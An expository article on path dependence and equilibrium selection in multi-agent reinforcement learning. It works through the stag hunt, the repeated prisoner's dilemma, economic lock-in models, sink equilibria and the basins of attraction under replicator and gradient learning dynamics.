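# Path dependence and equilibrium selection in multi-agent reinforcement learning

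## Background: why identical learners can end in different places

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. An agent can be a warehouse robot, a program that sets prices or a player in a simulated game. An agent learning alone in a fixed environment has one best achievable result. When several agents learn together, they can often settle into any of several outcomes, called equilibria, and two runs of the same code on the same game can reach different ones. Equilibrium selection is the question of which equilibrium the agents reach and what process decides it.

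The stag hunt is one of the smallest games that shows the problem. Two hunters choose at the same time, without talking, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

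If both agents hunt stag, an agent that switches to hare lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, an agent that switches to stag lowers its payoff from 3 to 0. Neither agent gains by switching alone, so all-stag and all-hare are both Nash equilibria. All-stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives both agents more.

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, stag earns 4p on average and hare earns 3, so stag is the better choice only when p is above 3/4. At exactly 3/4 the agent is indifferent, which gives a third equilibrium in which both agents randomise, but any small change in either agent's behaviour upsets it. Against a partner equally likely to choose either action, stag earns 2 on average and hare still earns 3. All-hare is therefore the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one whose action does better when the agent knows nothing about its partner. The threshold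 depends on the reward for hunting stag alone, which varies across published stag hunts. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the lone stag hunter 1, which lowers the threshold to 2/3.

### Learners and their games

A reward is the number an agent receives after it acts. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which may depend on what has happened before. Most environments also have a state, such as the positions of the robots on the warehouse floor. *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the standard model for such environments, the stochastic game. At each stage, every player picks an action, and the actions and current state together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each next state (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2015). Agents usually discount later rewards by a factor γ below 1 per step. The stag hunt is a stochastic game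 with a single state.

An independent learner updates its own policy from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Two update rules cover much of the field. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After seeing reward r and next state s′, the agent corrects the estimate by a fraction α of its error:

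Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then tries another, which is exploration. A policy-gradient learner skips the table of estimates. It writes its policy in terms of adjustable parameters θ and moves them in the direction that raises its own expected return V:

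θ ← θ + α ∇V(θ)

where the gradient ∇ covers the agent's own parameters only.

In the stag hunt, let the parameter in this second rule be the agent's own probability of hunting stag. If the partner hunts stag with probability q, the slope of the agent's return is 4q − 3. If both agents start at 0.8, both slopes are positive and both probabilities climb to 1. If both start at 0.7, both slopes are negative and both probabilities fall to 0. The agents and the game are the same in both runs, and only the starting probability differs, by 0.1.

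Treating the partner as a fixed part of the environment is accurate only while the partner's behavior doesn't change. Garrido-Merchán illustrates this by holding the partner's behavior fixed. If the partner always hunts stag or always hunts hare, the agent has an ordinary single-agent problem, and the right answer is to hunt the same animal. When both agents learn at once, the right answer for each depends on how far the other's learning has progressed.

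The same test gives a different result in the prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. A common choice is T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0. Against a frozen cooperator, defection earns 5 rather than 3, and against a frozen defector it earns 1 rather than 0. Defection is better in both cases, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated. With only one equilibrium, there is no selection problem. One arises when the players meet repeatedly and their policies can respond to the past. Permanent defection is still an equilibrium, but if the players care enough about later rounds, there are others, including some in which the threat of future defection keeps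 both sides cooperating.

### Lock-in, from economics

Economists encountered this problem before computer scientists did, and the term path dependence comes from economics. Puffert's *Path Dependence* defines it as the dependence of economic outcomes on the path of earlier outcomes rather than on current conditions alone. The best-known formal model is in Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), a first version of which circulated as *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

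Adopters arrive one at a time, and each picks technology A or technology B for good. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B, in random order, and each technology's payoff rises as more people adopt it. In Puffert's numerical version, an adopter who leans towards A initially gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and one who leans towards B gets the reverse. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random with each adoption. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, its extra payoff outweighs the taste for B, so adopters who lean towards B also choose A and the lead can only grow. The same happens in B's favour if B gets more than 20 adoptions ahead.

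An observer who knows every payoff in this market can predict that one technology will take all of it and can calculate the odds for each (here fifty-fifty), but cannot predict which one will win, because that depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive. Arthur contrasts this with diminishing returns, where a technology becomes less attractive as it spreads. In that case, whenever one technology gets too far ahead, new adopters choose the other. The gap then shrinks, and the market ends evenly split whatever the order of arrival.

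An urn is a simpler example of the same idea. It starts with one red and one black ball, and at each step we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same colour. The share of red balls settles down in every run, but to a random value. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that this value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with ten red balls and one black, the limit is still random but usually lies close to all red. The initial contents determine how likely each limit is, and the early draws mostly determine which one a run approaches.

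*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general urn, in which the chance of adding a black ball can be any function of the current share of black balls. Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovskii were among those who discovered it independently. If the function is close to 0 when the share is below 3/4 and close to 1 when it is above, the urn becomes a crude stag hunt in which each new hunter chooses based on the share of earlier hunters who chose stag. The share then ends up near 0 or near 1.

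Economists have disputed how much lock-in matters. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that a bad lock-in should rarely last if people can foresee it, since somebody can profit by steering the market to the better technology, for example by selling it below cost at first. Puffert replies that people typically lacked that foresight in the disputed cases. Independent learners lack it by design, because they respond to rewards they have already received and do not forecast what the partner will learn. They also cannot pay the partner to hunt stag. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument applies more to the people who train the learners, who can foresee both outcomes and may be able to intervene.

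### Three sources of path dependence

For learning agents, path dependence means that the long-run outcome depends on the starting point, on chance events during learning, or on the order in which training settings change. The two policy-gradient runs above ended differently because one started from 0.8 and the other from 0.7. The set of starting points that lead to a given outcome is called its basin of attraction.

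Random exploration can undo a good start. For example, two Q-learners in the stag hunt both value stag at 4 and hare at 3, so both hunt stag. With α = 0.1 and each round treated separately, an estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. Then one agent, exploring, happens to hunt hare three rounds in a row. The other earns nothing from hunting stag alone, so its estimate for stag falls from 4 to 3.6, then 3.24, then 2.92, which is below 3, and it switches to hare. When the explorer returns to stag, it also earns nothing, and after three such rounds it switches to hare too, unless the other agent happens to explore stag before then and the pair goes back to hunting stag together. With a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random draws), the three exploratory rounds might never occur in a row before training ends.

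The order in which training settings change is a less obvious source of difference, because two runs can start at the same point, finish with identical settings and still differ. Suppose agents choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(payoff/T), where the temperature T sets how much they explore. Two agents who both hunt stag keep doing so while T is close to 0. If the trainer raises T slowly, each hunts stag a little less reliably, which lowers the payoff of stag for the other and makes the other less reliable too. By direct calculation from the payoffs above, the agents still settle on mostly stag until T reaches about 0.28, when each hunts stag about 92% of the time. Slightly above that, no mostly-stag resting point exists, so both shift to hare, and they stay there even if T is lowered back to 0.

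Exploration can also move a group to the better equilibrium. Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, modelled a population stuck with a wasteful technology while a better one was available. As they raised exploration past its critical level, the share using the wasteful technology dropped abruptly from 69% to 15%, and when they reset exploration to zero, the rest of the population switched too. Heavy exploration makes everyone's behaviour close to random, which favours whichever action does better against a random partner. That action was the efficient technology in their model, but it is hare in the stag hunt. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that working out which equilibrium the agents reach requires the whole history of the exploration setting, not just its final value.

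### What path dependence is not

Training runs that differ now may still be converging to the same result. Mailler describes a second urn in which every draw adds balls of both colours. The shares in it approach roughly 37% and 63% from any start, even from a million red balls and one black. After a thousand draws from that start, the urn is still more than 99% red, and anyone comparing it with an evenly filled one would probably conclude that the starting mix had determined the outcome. Arthur provides a clearer test. He calls a process ergodic if different sequences of small events lead, with probability one, to the same eventual result. In such a process the effect of early events disappears, however slowly. For training runs, the equivalent test is whether the gap between seeds keeps shrinking as training continues.

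Cycles and chaos are a separate issue from path dependence, because they concern whether learning settles at all. In a cycle, the agents' policies keep changing in response to one another and repeatedly return to where they were. Garrido-Merchán warns that the reward curve can stay flat while this happens, so the run looks finished. In chaos, the policies stay within bounds but never repeat, and tiny initial differences grow until the path is unpredictable. Neither implies path dependence. If every starting point leads to the same cycle, the long-run outcome doesn't depend on where the agents started. But a game can have two cycles, in which case the agents' history determines which one they enter.

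### Why a convergence proof leaves the question open

Much of the theory in this field consists of proofs that some algorithm converges to an equilibrium. The stag hunt shows how such a proof can be correct but of little help in predicting the outcome. The game has a potential, a single score that changes, whenever one agent switches actions, by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. The score can be set at 0 when both agents hunt hare, −2 when both hunt stag, and −3 when they choose differently. Policy-gradient learning with small enough steps increases this score until it reaches a local maximum, except from rare starting points exactly on the boundary between the two outcomes. Both all-hare and all-stag are local maxima, so a proof of convergence doesn't establish which one the agents will reach.

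Convergence proofs for wider classes of games often assume that learning starts near an equilibrium. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, build on one such result, that policy gradient converges to a suitably stable equilibrium if it starts close enough to it. They note that this result doesn't establish which equilibrium learning reaches from an arbitrary start. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, similarly object that most research either proves convergence to some equilibrium or bounds how bad the worst one can be, although the equilibria of one game can differ enormously in their value to the group.

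D'Andrea and Light (2026) argue in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, in general stochastic games, standard decentralised algorithms should not usually be expected to reach a Markov perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium from every state. For two standard types of algorithm, they prove that the long-run record of states and policies approaches a larger set, in which no agent could do better on average by replacing its current action in some state with one fixed alternative. In their example, two players decide whether to pay for an investment that benefits both. The exact equilibria allow only three combinations of investment probabilities, while the larger set allows a two-dimensional region of them, including one where each player invests a third of the time. D'Andrea and Light also prove a converse, that for every point in the set, some algorithm that meets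 the same two basic learning requirements ends up there. Knowing that the agents meet these requirements therefore narrows the outcome only to the set, and where the agents end up within it depends on the particular algorithm and its history.

A forecaster can work in stages. The first is to list the outcomes the agents could reach, since a forecaster can't estimate the odds of an outcome that isn't on the list. The next is to work out which starting points lead to which outcome, and how long the start keeps mattering when noise can knock the agents from one basin into another. These steps assume that learning settles, so the forecaster then checks for cycles and chaos. Games with many steps and large neural networks are too complex for these calculations and require experiments instead. Pricing algorithms are a case where the answer matters to people outside the laboratory. After that, the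 forecaster can look at ways to change the outcome, through exploration, update rules and rewards, or by shaping what the other agents learn. Deployed language-model agents come last because it is least clear how much of the theory applies to them.

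## Listing the outcomes the agents could reach

The payoff table was enough to find every equilibrium of the single-round stag hunt. When agents meet repeatedly, the possible outcomes also depend on how much the agents remember and how much they value later rounds. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that both effects can be worked out by hand.

### One round of memory

Suppose each agent remembers only the previous round, which has four possible outcomes: both agents cooperated, only the partner defected, only the agent defected, or both defected. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each outcome, so each player has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of policies, called profiles. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) tested whether each of the 16 policies is the best reply,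 after all four outcomes, to a partner using the same policy. Except at a few exact combinations of payoffs and discount factor, only three policies can meet this condition.

| Policy | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the agent defected | After both defected | Equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect | defect | always |
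| Grim trigger | cooperate | defect | defect | defect | γ > (T − R)/(T − P) |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect | cooperate | γ > (T − R)/(R − P) |

Defection is the best reply to a partner that always defects, just as it is in a single round, so permanent defection is on the list for any payoffs and any discount factor.

An agent using grim trigger cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation, so a single defection by either side ends cooperation for good. The defector gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round. The discounted losses add up to γ(R − P)/(1 − γ), which exceeds the gain when γ is above (T − R)/(T − P). With the usual payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, that threshold is 1/2.

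An agent using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if it earned T or R and changes it if it earned P or S. After one defection, both agents defect for a round and then go back to cooperating. The defector still gains T − R but loses R − P only once, a round later, so γ has to exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With the usual payoffs this ratio is 1, so no discount factor is high enough and win-stay, lose-shift can't be on the list. If the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 4, the threshold falls to 1/3, and the policy returns to the list when γ is above that.

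Tit-for-tat, in which an agent copies its partner's last action, is missing from the list, although it is probably the best-known way to sustain cooperation. A partner playing tit-for-tat will cooperate next whenever the agent has just cooperated, whatever the partner did. The agent therefore faces the same future after mutual cooperation as after a round in which only the partner defected, so the same action is best in both cases. Tit-for-tat requires the agent to cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, so it can be a best reply to itself only if the two actions have exactly the same value.

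Garrido-Merchán nevertheless counts tit-for-tat as an equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3, but that calculation covers only whether an agent gains by deviating from mutual cooperation. Usui and Ueda's test is more suitable for learners that keep exploring, because they eventually reach all four cases. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, use the same three policies as the possible equilibria for Q-learners that never stop exploring.

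### What a cooperation rate measures

Garrido-Merchán gives a numerical example of the grim-trigger threshold. An agent facing a grim-trigger partner earns 3 in every round if it always cooperates, or 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round if it defects. At γ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5.0 in total and defecting 5.67. At γ = 0.5 both are worth 6.0, and at γ = 0.6 cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. Garrido-Merchán concludes that an experimenter who finds defection at 0.4 and cooperation at 0.6 has measured the threshold, not a property of the learning algorithm.

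When the discount factor is below 1/2, no equilibrium sustains permanent cooperation, however long the agents' memory, because they have no harsher punishment than permanent defection. Above 1/2, permanent cooperation and permanent defection are both equilibrium outcomes. Two algorithms that both use a discount factor of 0.6 can therefore have different cooperation rates because they select different equilibria.

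Memory also affects which outcomes are equilibria. Agents that remember nothing cannot respond to a defection, so mutual defection is their only equilibrium at any discount factor. If only one of two algorithms is given a network with memory, the comparison is partly between the networks. A shared random seed can add outcomes because agents that see the same random numbers can use them to coordinate, for example on whose turn it is to defect. A published cooperation rate is hard to interpret without knowing these settings.

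### Longer memory and the folk theorem

With n rounds of memory there are 4ⁿ possible histories and 2 to the power 4ⁿ deterministic policies. That makes 16 policies for one round, 65,536 for two and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for three. Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, found three two-round policies that form new symmetric equilibria, without checking every policy. Ueda also proved that an equilibrium of this kind remains one when the agents' memory grows, because an agent gains nothing by considering older rounds that its partner ignores.

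The folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin proved for discounted games in 1986, describes how long the list can get. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. For any pair of average payoffs that the agents could obtain by mixing the four outcomes of a round, with both payoffs above 1, some equilibrium gives them exactly that pair if they are patient enough, can remember the whole history and share a source of random numbers. For example, both could earn 3, or one could earn 4.3 while the other earns 1.01. Garrido-Merchán points out that knowing two agents have reached an equilibrium of this game therefore rules out almost nothing.

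A list of every equilibrium is therefore too long to be much use in forecasting. It is more useful to follow the changes that self-interested agents would make and list the outcomes where they get stuck.

### The better-response graph

Draw a point for every profile, and draw an arrow from one profile to another if they differ in a single player's action and that player does at least as well after the switch. The result is the better-response graph, which some authors call the preference graph. For the stag hunt it looks like this, with the agent's action first:

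```
(stag, stag) <------ (stag, hare)
     ^                    |
     |                    v
(hare, stag) ------> (hare, hare)
```

No arrow leaves (stag, stag) or (hare, hare), so agents that switch one at a time, and only when switching raises their own reward, stop at one of these two outcomes. The graph leaves out the equilibrium in which both agents randomise, but this doesn't matter for forecasting because that equilibrium is unstable.

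In a second game, each player picks A, B or C. The agent is rewarded for matching its partner, and the partner is rewarded for picking the letter after the agent's, with A following C.

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent picks A** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent picks B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent picks C** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Six of the nine profiles form a loop:

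(A, A) → (A, B) → (B, B) → (B, C) → (C, C) → (C, A) → (A, A)

At each step of the loop, one player raises its payoff from 1 to 2 and the other's falls from 2 to 1. Arrows lead into the loop from the three profiles where both players get 0, but none lead back. The payoffs are ordered as in a game that Shapley published in 1964 to show that a natural learning rule can fail to converge.

*Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) introduced the term sink equilibrium for a set of profiles that no arrow leaves and within which every profile can reach every other. If there are no ties, a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which no player randomises) is a sink equilibrium with a single profile. The loop above is a sink equilibrium with six profiles. Many games have no pure Nash equilibrium, but every finite game has a sink equilibrium, because a long enough random walk along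 the arrows ends in a set it cannot leave. Goemans and colleagues drew arrows only for a player's best available switch. Later work on learning usually draws an arrow for every switch that does not lower the player's payoff.

The points can also be policy profiles, such as the 256 in the memory-one prisoner's dilemma, and then ties in payoff matter. Suppose two agents use grim trigger and start from mutual cooperation. One of them can switch to always cooperating without changing its payoff, since nobody is defecting. The other then gains by switching to permanent defection. This graph therefore has a path out of the grim-trigger pair, even though the pair is an equilibrium. Occasional exploratory defections remove the tie, because an agent that always cooperates then does worse against a grim-trigger partner than one that defects back.

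### Sink equilibria and attractors

The arrows describe agents that switch outright, one at a time. Learning agents usually adjust their probabilities gradually and all at once. A standard model of this is replicator dynamics, in which the probability x of an action changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (payoff of the action − the agent's average payoff)

The replicator dynamic is the limit, as the step size approaches zero, of multiplicative weights, a learning rule that multiplies each action's weight by an exponential of its payoff. An attractor is a set of mixed profiles (combinations of the players' action probabilities) that learning approaches from every nearby starting point and that contains no smaller such set. In the stag hunt, the attractors are all-stag and all-hare, the same two profiles as the sinks.

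Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested in 2019 that sink equilibria could serve as a guide to the attractors of any game. Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved part of this by showing that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium. Since attractors do not overlap, a game cannot have more attractors than sink equilibria. Biggar and Shames also conjectured that the two correspond one to one.

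Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disproved the conjecture. Their three-player counterexample contains a smaller game in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone gets 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. From (0, 0, 0), any single switch leads to a profile with exactly one 1, where nobody wants to move again. The smaller game therefore has no path of arrows from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). But suppose all three players start with the same small probability w of choosing 1 and learn together. Under replicator dynamics,

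dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

which is never negative. The probability climbs towards 1/2, and after the slightest push beyond 1/2 it climbs on to 1. In the full game, extra actions place (0, 0, 0) in one sink equilibrium and (1, 1, 1) in another. Any attractor that contains (0, 0, 0) must then contain (1, 1, 1) too, so the first sink has no attractor to itself. The graph misses this route because it allows only one player to move at a time. Biggar and Papadimitriou also constructed a two-player game with two sinks and a single attractor.

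The exact match does hold for potential games such as the stag hunt, and Biggar and Shames (2023), in *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games*, proved it for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For other two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou give a test. It considers each way of restricting both players to two actions so that three of the four resulting profiles lie in the sink and one lies outside. At the profile diagonally opposite the outside one, the test adds up what each player would gain by switching alone to its action in the outside profile. If the total is never above zero, the attractor consists of exactly the mixed profiles that put all their probability on profiles in the sink. In the letter game, for example, (B, A) is outside the loop and (A, B) is opposite it. At (A, B), the agent would gain 1 by switching to B and the partner would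 lose 1 by switching to A, so the total is zero. The same holds for the other corners, so the loop is an attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, have since proved that every sink equilibrium that is a simple loop is an attractor, regardless of the size of the payoffs or the number of players.

For more complicated sinks, the arrows may not be enough to predict where learning ends. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) studies a family of learning rules, including replicator dynamics, in which agents favour actions with high cumulative payoffs. It presents a game with three players and two actions each in which learning drifts away from the sink even when it starts right beside it. While two of the players are randomising, the third gains by switching and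 leaves the sink before the other two have moved on. The paper also presents four games that have identical arrows and differ in a single payoff, yet learning ends in different places.

They propose a test that uses payoff sizes and works for any number of players. The test pairs each profile inside a set with each profile outside it and adds up what each player would gain by switching alone from its inside action to its outside one. If the total is negative for every such pair, the set marks out an attractor. The arrows are enough when the set consists of every combination of actions from a restricted list for each player, because in a game without ties such a set is stable exactly when no arrow leaves it. A forecaster who lists the sinks will therefore not miss an attractor of replicator dynamics, but may count two outcomes where there is one or understate the size of an outcome.

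### The cost of making the list

Finding the sinks takes little computation when the full payoff table is available. Hakim, Milionis and colleagues (2024) show in *Swim till You Sink* that the time grows almost in proportion to the size of the table. For each player and each combination of the others' actions, their method sorts the player's actions by payoff and draws an arrow from each to the one with the next-higher payoff, adding an extra arrow where there are ties. This leaves at most two arrows per profile for each player without changing which profiles can reach which. A standard graph algorithm then finds the sinks.

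Listing every outcome is difficult because the table can be very large. Twenty agents with two actions each have about a million profiles, and forty have about a trillion. Two prisoner's dilemma players who each remember two rounds have 4.3 billion pairs of policies. In complex environments, researchers also have to estimate the payoffs by experiment before they can draw any arrows.

Large games often have a compact description instead, such as a rule that each robot's reward depends only on its neighbours. Finding the sinks from such a description is PSPACE-complete, as Hakim and colleagues note from earlier work. This makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, and computer scientists expect the worst cases to take exponentially long. Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) proved in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*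 that it can be just as hard to tell whether a given profile belongs to a sink. Their result covers several types of game, including some in which players share resources, such as roads, that become slower with use. They construct a game that simulates a computer with limited memory, so that a particular profile lies in a sink exactly when the computer runs forever. Even a rough estimate of the probability of ending at a given profile can therefore be infeasible to compute, since it would have to distinguish zero from a small positive number.

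*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) considers all games without ties that have at least one pure Nash equilibrium. When there are many players and few actions, in all but a tiny fraction of these games, best responses can lead from any profile that is not a pure equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. Each sink is then a single profile, so the list contains only pure equilibria. The games that people design are not random draws from this collection, but the stag hunt has the same property, since both mismatched profiles have an arrow to all-stag and an arrow to all-hare. In such games, the arrows alone do not narrow down which equilibrium agents will reach from any other profile, so a forecaster also needs the probability of reaching each one.

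## Working out which starting points lead to which outcome

The probability of an outcome is the probability that the starting point falls in its basin of attraction. To calculate it, a forecaster writes the learning rule as equations of motion for the agents' policies, finds the separatrix (the boundary between two basins), and measures the region on each side under the distribution of starting points. The stag hunt is small enough to do all of this by hand.

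Let x be the agent's probability of hunting stag and y its partner's. Hunting stag then earns the agent 4y − 3 more than hunting hare, and earns the partner 4x − 3 more.

### From learning rules to equations

If uᵢ is the expected payoff of action i and δ is the step size, one step of multiplicative weights is

xᵢ ← xᵢ exp(δuᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(δuⱼ)

For small δ, exp(δu) is close to 1 + δu. The numerator is then about xᵢ(1 + δuᵢ) and the denominator about 1 + δū, where ū is the agent's average payoff. The probability therefore changes by about δxᵢ(uᵢ − ū) per step, with an error proportional to δ². Dividing by δ and letting it shrink to zero leaves the replicator dynamics. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, reach the same equation from two other starting points, a model of competing genotypes and a model of people who copy others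 with higher payoffs. In the stag hunt it becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 3)
dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 3)

Plain gradient ascent on the action probabilities, the rule behind the earlier runs from 0.8 and 0.7, is simpler:

dx/dt = 4y − 3
dy/dt = 4x − 3

with each probability stopping when it reaches 0 or 1. The two rules always agree on the direction in which an agent moves, but the replicator's extra factor x(1 − x) makes an agent slow to change when it is nearly certain of its action. At x = 0.95 the factor is 0.0475, about a fifth of its value at x = 0.5.

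Many policy-gradient programs adjust a score θ and compute the probability from it as x = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The slope of x with respect to θ is x(1 − x), which appears once in the gradient and again when the change in θ is converted into a change in x. This gives dx/dt = x²(1 − x)²(4y − 3), so an agent with x near 0 or 1 changes even more slowly than under the replicator dynamics.

Q-learning with softmax exploration picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. In a single-state game with each round treated separately, the estimate moves towards the expected payoff at the rate dQᵢ/dt = α(uᵢ − Qᵢ). Differentiating the choice probabilities and replacing Qᵢ with T ln xᵢ, which differs from it only by a constant shared by all actions, gives

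dxᵢ/dt = (α/T) xᵢ [ uᵢ − ū − T(ln xᵢ − Σⱼ xⱼ ln xⱼ) ]

The part without logarithms is the replicator equation. The terms with logarithms come from entropy, a measure of how random the policy is, and push the agent towards choosing all actions equally often. For the stag hunt, the bracket reduces to (1 − x)[4y − 3 − T ln(x/(1 − x))]. This derivation assumes that the agent updates all its estimates equally often. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimate for a rarely chosen action can stay out of date for a long time.

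### The basins of the stag hunt

To find the separatrix under the replicator dynamics, divide the equation for y by the equation for x, which removes time, and collect the terms in each variable:

(4y − 3)/(y(1 − y)) dy = (4x − 3)/(x(1 − x)) dx

The right-hand fraction equals 1/(1 − x) − 3/x, and the left-hand one has the same form in y. Integrating both sides shows that the ratio of x³(1 − x) to y³(1 − y) stays constant along any path. The separatrix runs through the equilibrium at which both agents hunt stag with probability 3/4, where this ratio is 1. Every point on it therefore satisfies x³(1 − x) = y³(1 − y), or x³ − y³ = x⁴ − y⁴. Dividing by x − y removes the diagonal, which is a path leading away from that equilibrium, and leaves the separatrix:

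(x + y)(x² + y²) = x² + xy + y²

Now suppose that each agent's starting probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other's. The chance of all-stag is then the area of the unit square beyond this curve. In polar coordinates, with x = r cos φ and y = r sin φ, the curve is

r = (1 + sin φ cos φ)/(sin φ + cos φ)

The area between the curve and the origin is half the integral of r² from φ = 0 to φ = π/2, which equals 1/4 + 3π/16. The stag basin is the remaining 3/4 − 3π/16, or about 16.1% of the square.

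The separatrix is easier to find for plain gradient ascent. Adding the two equations gives d(x + y)/dt = 4(x + y) − 6, so the sum of the two probabilities grows if it starts above 3/2 and shrinks if it starts below. The separatrix is therefore the straight line x + y = 3/2. The stag basin is the right triangle above this line, which has legs of length 1/2 and covers 12.5% of the square.

Plain gradient ascent and the replicator dynamics lead to different outcomes when the agents start at x = 0.95 and y = 0.5. At that point, the first agent does better with hare and the second with stag. Under plain gradient ascent, the first agent moves towards hare slightly faster than the second moves towards stag, and both end up hunting hare. Under the replicator dynamics, the first agent changes slowly enough for the second to join it, and both end up hunting stag.

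The starting distribution matters just as much. If both agents start from the same random value, for example because they are copies of one program, then x = y throughout. They reach all-stag whenever that value is above 3/4, so the chance of all-stag is 25% under either rule.

Changing the payoffs also moves the boundary. If hunting stag alone earns 1 instead of 0, the threshold for preferring stag falls from 3/4 to 2/3. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) gives the exact size of the stag basin under replicator dynamics when the threshold is 2/3, which is (18 − 2√3π)/27, or about 26.4%. The other figures in the table follow from the equations above. Of these, the two for gradient ascent on a score with independent starts come from numerical integration.

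| Chance of all-stag | Plain gradient | Replicator | Gradient on a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent starts, lone stag hunter earns 0** | 12.5% | 16.1% | about 20% |
| **Independent starts, lone stag hunter earns 1** | 22.2% | 26.4% | about 30% |
| **Shared start, lone stag hunter earns 0** | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Shared start, lone stag hunter earns 1** | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

All of these odds assume starting probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Neural-network policies often start out choosing their actions about equally often, which puts both agents near x = y = 0.5. That point is well inside the hare basin for every rule and both payoffs in the table, so nearly every such run would end at all-hare. The odds of an outcome therefore depend on the game, the learning rule and the starting distribution.

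Exploration also shifts the boundary. With softmax Q-learning at T = 0.2, two agents that start with the same probability of choosing stag reach the mostly-stag outcome only if that probability is above about 0.83. If their shared starting probability is drawn at random, the chance of reaching that outcome falls from 25% to about 17%.

### Where the equations fail

The equations describe infinitely small steps, and learning with finite steps can behave very differently. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show this with a population whose members meet in pairs and gain only if they choose different actions. Under the replicator dynamics, the share choosing each action converges to an equilibrium from any mixed start. If the two possible gains are scaled to add up to 1 and p is the equilibrium share, multiplicative weights converges only when the step size δ is at most 2/(p(1 − p)), which is 8 for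 an even split. Above that limit, the population alternates between two values if the gains are equal. If they are unequal, a large enough step makes the motion chaotic. Multiplying each weight by 1 + δu instead of exp(δu) gives the same replicator equation as the steps shrink, but it converges at any step size.

Large steps can also put a starting point in the wrong basin without causing lasting instability. From the earlier starting point of x = 0.95 and y = 0.5, multiplicative weights with δ = 1 takes both agents to stag, as the replicator dynamics predict. With δ = 4, the first update cuts x to 0.26 and raises y to 0.96. The second raises x to 0.91 and cuts y to 0.01, and both agents then settle on hare.

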